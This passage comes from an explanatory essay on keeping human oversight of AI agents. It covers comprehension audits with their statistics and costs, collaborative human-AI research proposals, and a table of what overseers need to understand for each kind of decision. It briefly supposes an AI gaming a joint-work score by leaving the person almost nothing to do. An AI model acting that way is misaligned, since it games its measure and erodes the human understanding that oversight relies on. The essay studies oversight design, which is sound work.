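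Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If people don't understand a share f of the contributions, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 25%, 17 audits will find a failure 99% of the time. When f is 5%, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance of finding one. As with spot checks of an agent's confident answers, passing every audit doesn't rule out failures. A team that passed all 17 could plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 16%.

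Nobody has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, including 132 in meetings (22 meetings of 90 minutes with four people each). That excludes training the auditors and giving them access to internal systems. This is a small expense for a large AI company, and the delays after a failure would probably cost far more.

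The audits might also change how staff work between meetings. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They expect staff to try harder to understand their work if they may have to explain it, but only a pilot could show whether this happens.

A team that explains a poor experiment perfectly could still pass, because the grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement separately from failures of understanding. The auditors also have to be experts. In a hospital version, an auditor might ask the manager which patients could not appear among the readmissions and discover the problem when she couldn't answer, but an auditor who had never heard of competing risks would not think to ask.

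Competition is another obstacle. The audits let human understanding keep pace with agents partly by delaying the agents' work, so a company that adopts them may fall behind competitors that don't. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues would like governments to require them eventually.

### Doing the research together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) hope to avoid the choice between speed and understanding. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing the problem to analysing the errors, instead of AI that improves itself alone. People and AI would improve each other's abilities. Weston and Foerster argue that developers improved coding models by deliberately working on coding, and could make AI a better research partner by creating tests and training data for collaboration.

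Weston and Foerster believe that collaboration between people and AI would be both faster and safer than full automation, but their paper doesn't test this with an experiment. The claim about speed is more doubtful, because they expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and as it does, waiting for a human partner will slow the work more. If developers scored only the quality of the joint work, an AI could do well by leaving the person almost nothing to do, so they would also need to test what the person could explain or do alone afterwards.

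A related proposal, human-guided agentic research, focuses on the tools and habits people need to direct groups of agents. It distinguishes work with a defined goal, such as making a program faster, from exploratory work, where nobody knows in advance what a good result would look like. In exploratory work, an overseer has to judge the agents' choices about which paths to take and which to abandon, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows from it. She would therefore help make the important decisions along the way instead of reading a report at the end.

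Making those choices would give her more practice than approving finished work. It would also take more of her time, and she would depend on the agents, or on software that monitors them, to identify the important decision points. Tools designed around current models' faults may soon be out of date. The proposal is so far an untested research agenda, and it calls for studies with real users to find out which tools help.

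### What does an overseer need to understand?

All of these proposals face the objection that people already rely on things they don't understand. An airline captain can't explain the metallurgy of a turbine blade, and a hospital director doesn't know how the scanners work. If people had to understand everything an agent did, they would lose most of the benefit of using one. Even under comprehension audits, people don't have to explain the inner workings of AI models, and a team can divide the rest among its members.

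The comparison is fair up to a point. The captain can rely on the blade because engineers understand it, have tested it and can answer questions about it. When an agent has done the work, there may be nobody in that position. An overseer can safely leave much to other people, but she should know whether anyone understands the agent's work and has tested it.

How much she needs to understand herself depends on the decision in front of her.

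| Decision | What she needs to understand | What could keep this up |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a step that is easy to undo | What it changes and how to reverse it | Reversing a few steps as a drill |
| Accept a result | What it leaves out and what would make it wrong | Reviewing work with planted errors |
| Act on a result that could hurt people | Who could be harmed and how anyone would notice | Following up earlier decisions |
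| Rate work for training | How correct work differs from work that only looks correct | Comparing past ratings with confirmed answers |
| Take over when the agent fails | How to do the work | Regular practice without AI |

The hospital manager can accept or reject the report on the discharge rule without knowing how to calculate a standard error, as long as she knows to ask about the patients who didn't come back. She never has to take over the analysis at short notice, because if the agent fails, she can keep the old rule for another month while the hospital finds a statistician.

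The payroll clerk has no such margin, because 200 people expect to be paid on Friday. Her employer should have her do part of the payroll by hand every month, even though the agent is faster and makes fewer mistakes. This will look like a waste of money while the agent is working, but it would be too late to start after the agent fails.
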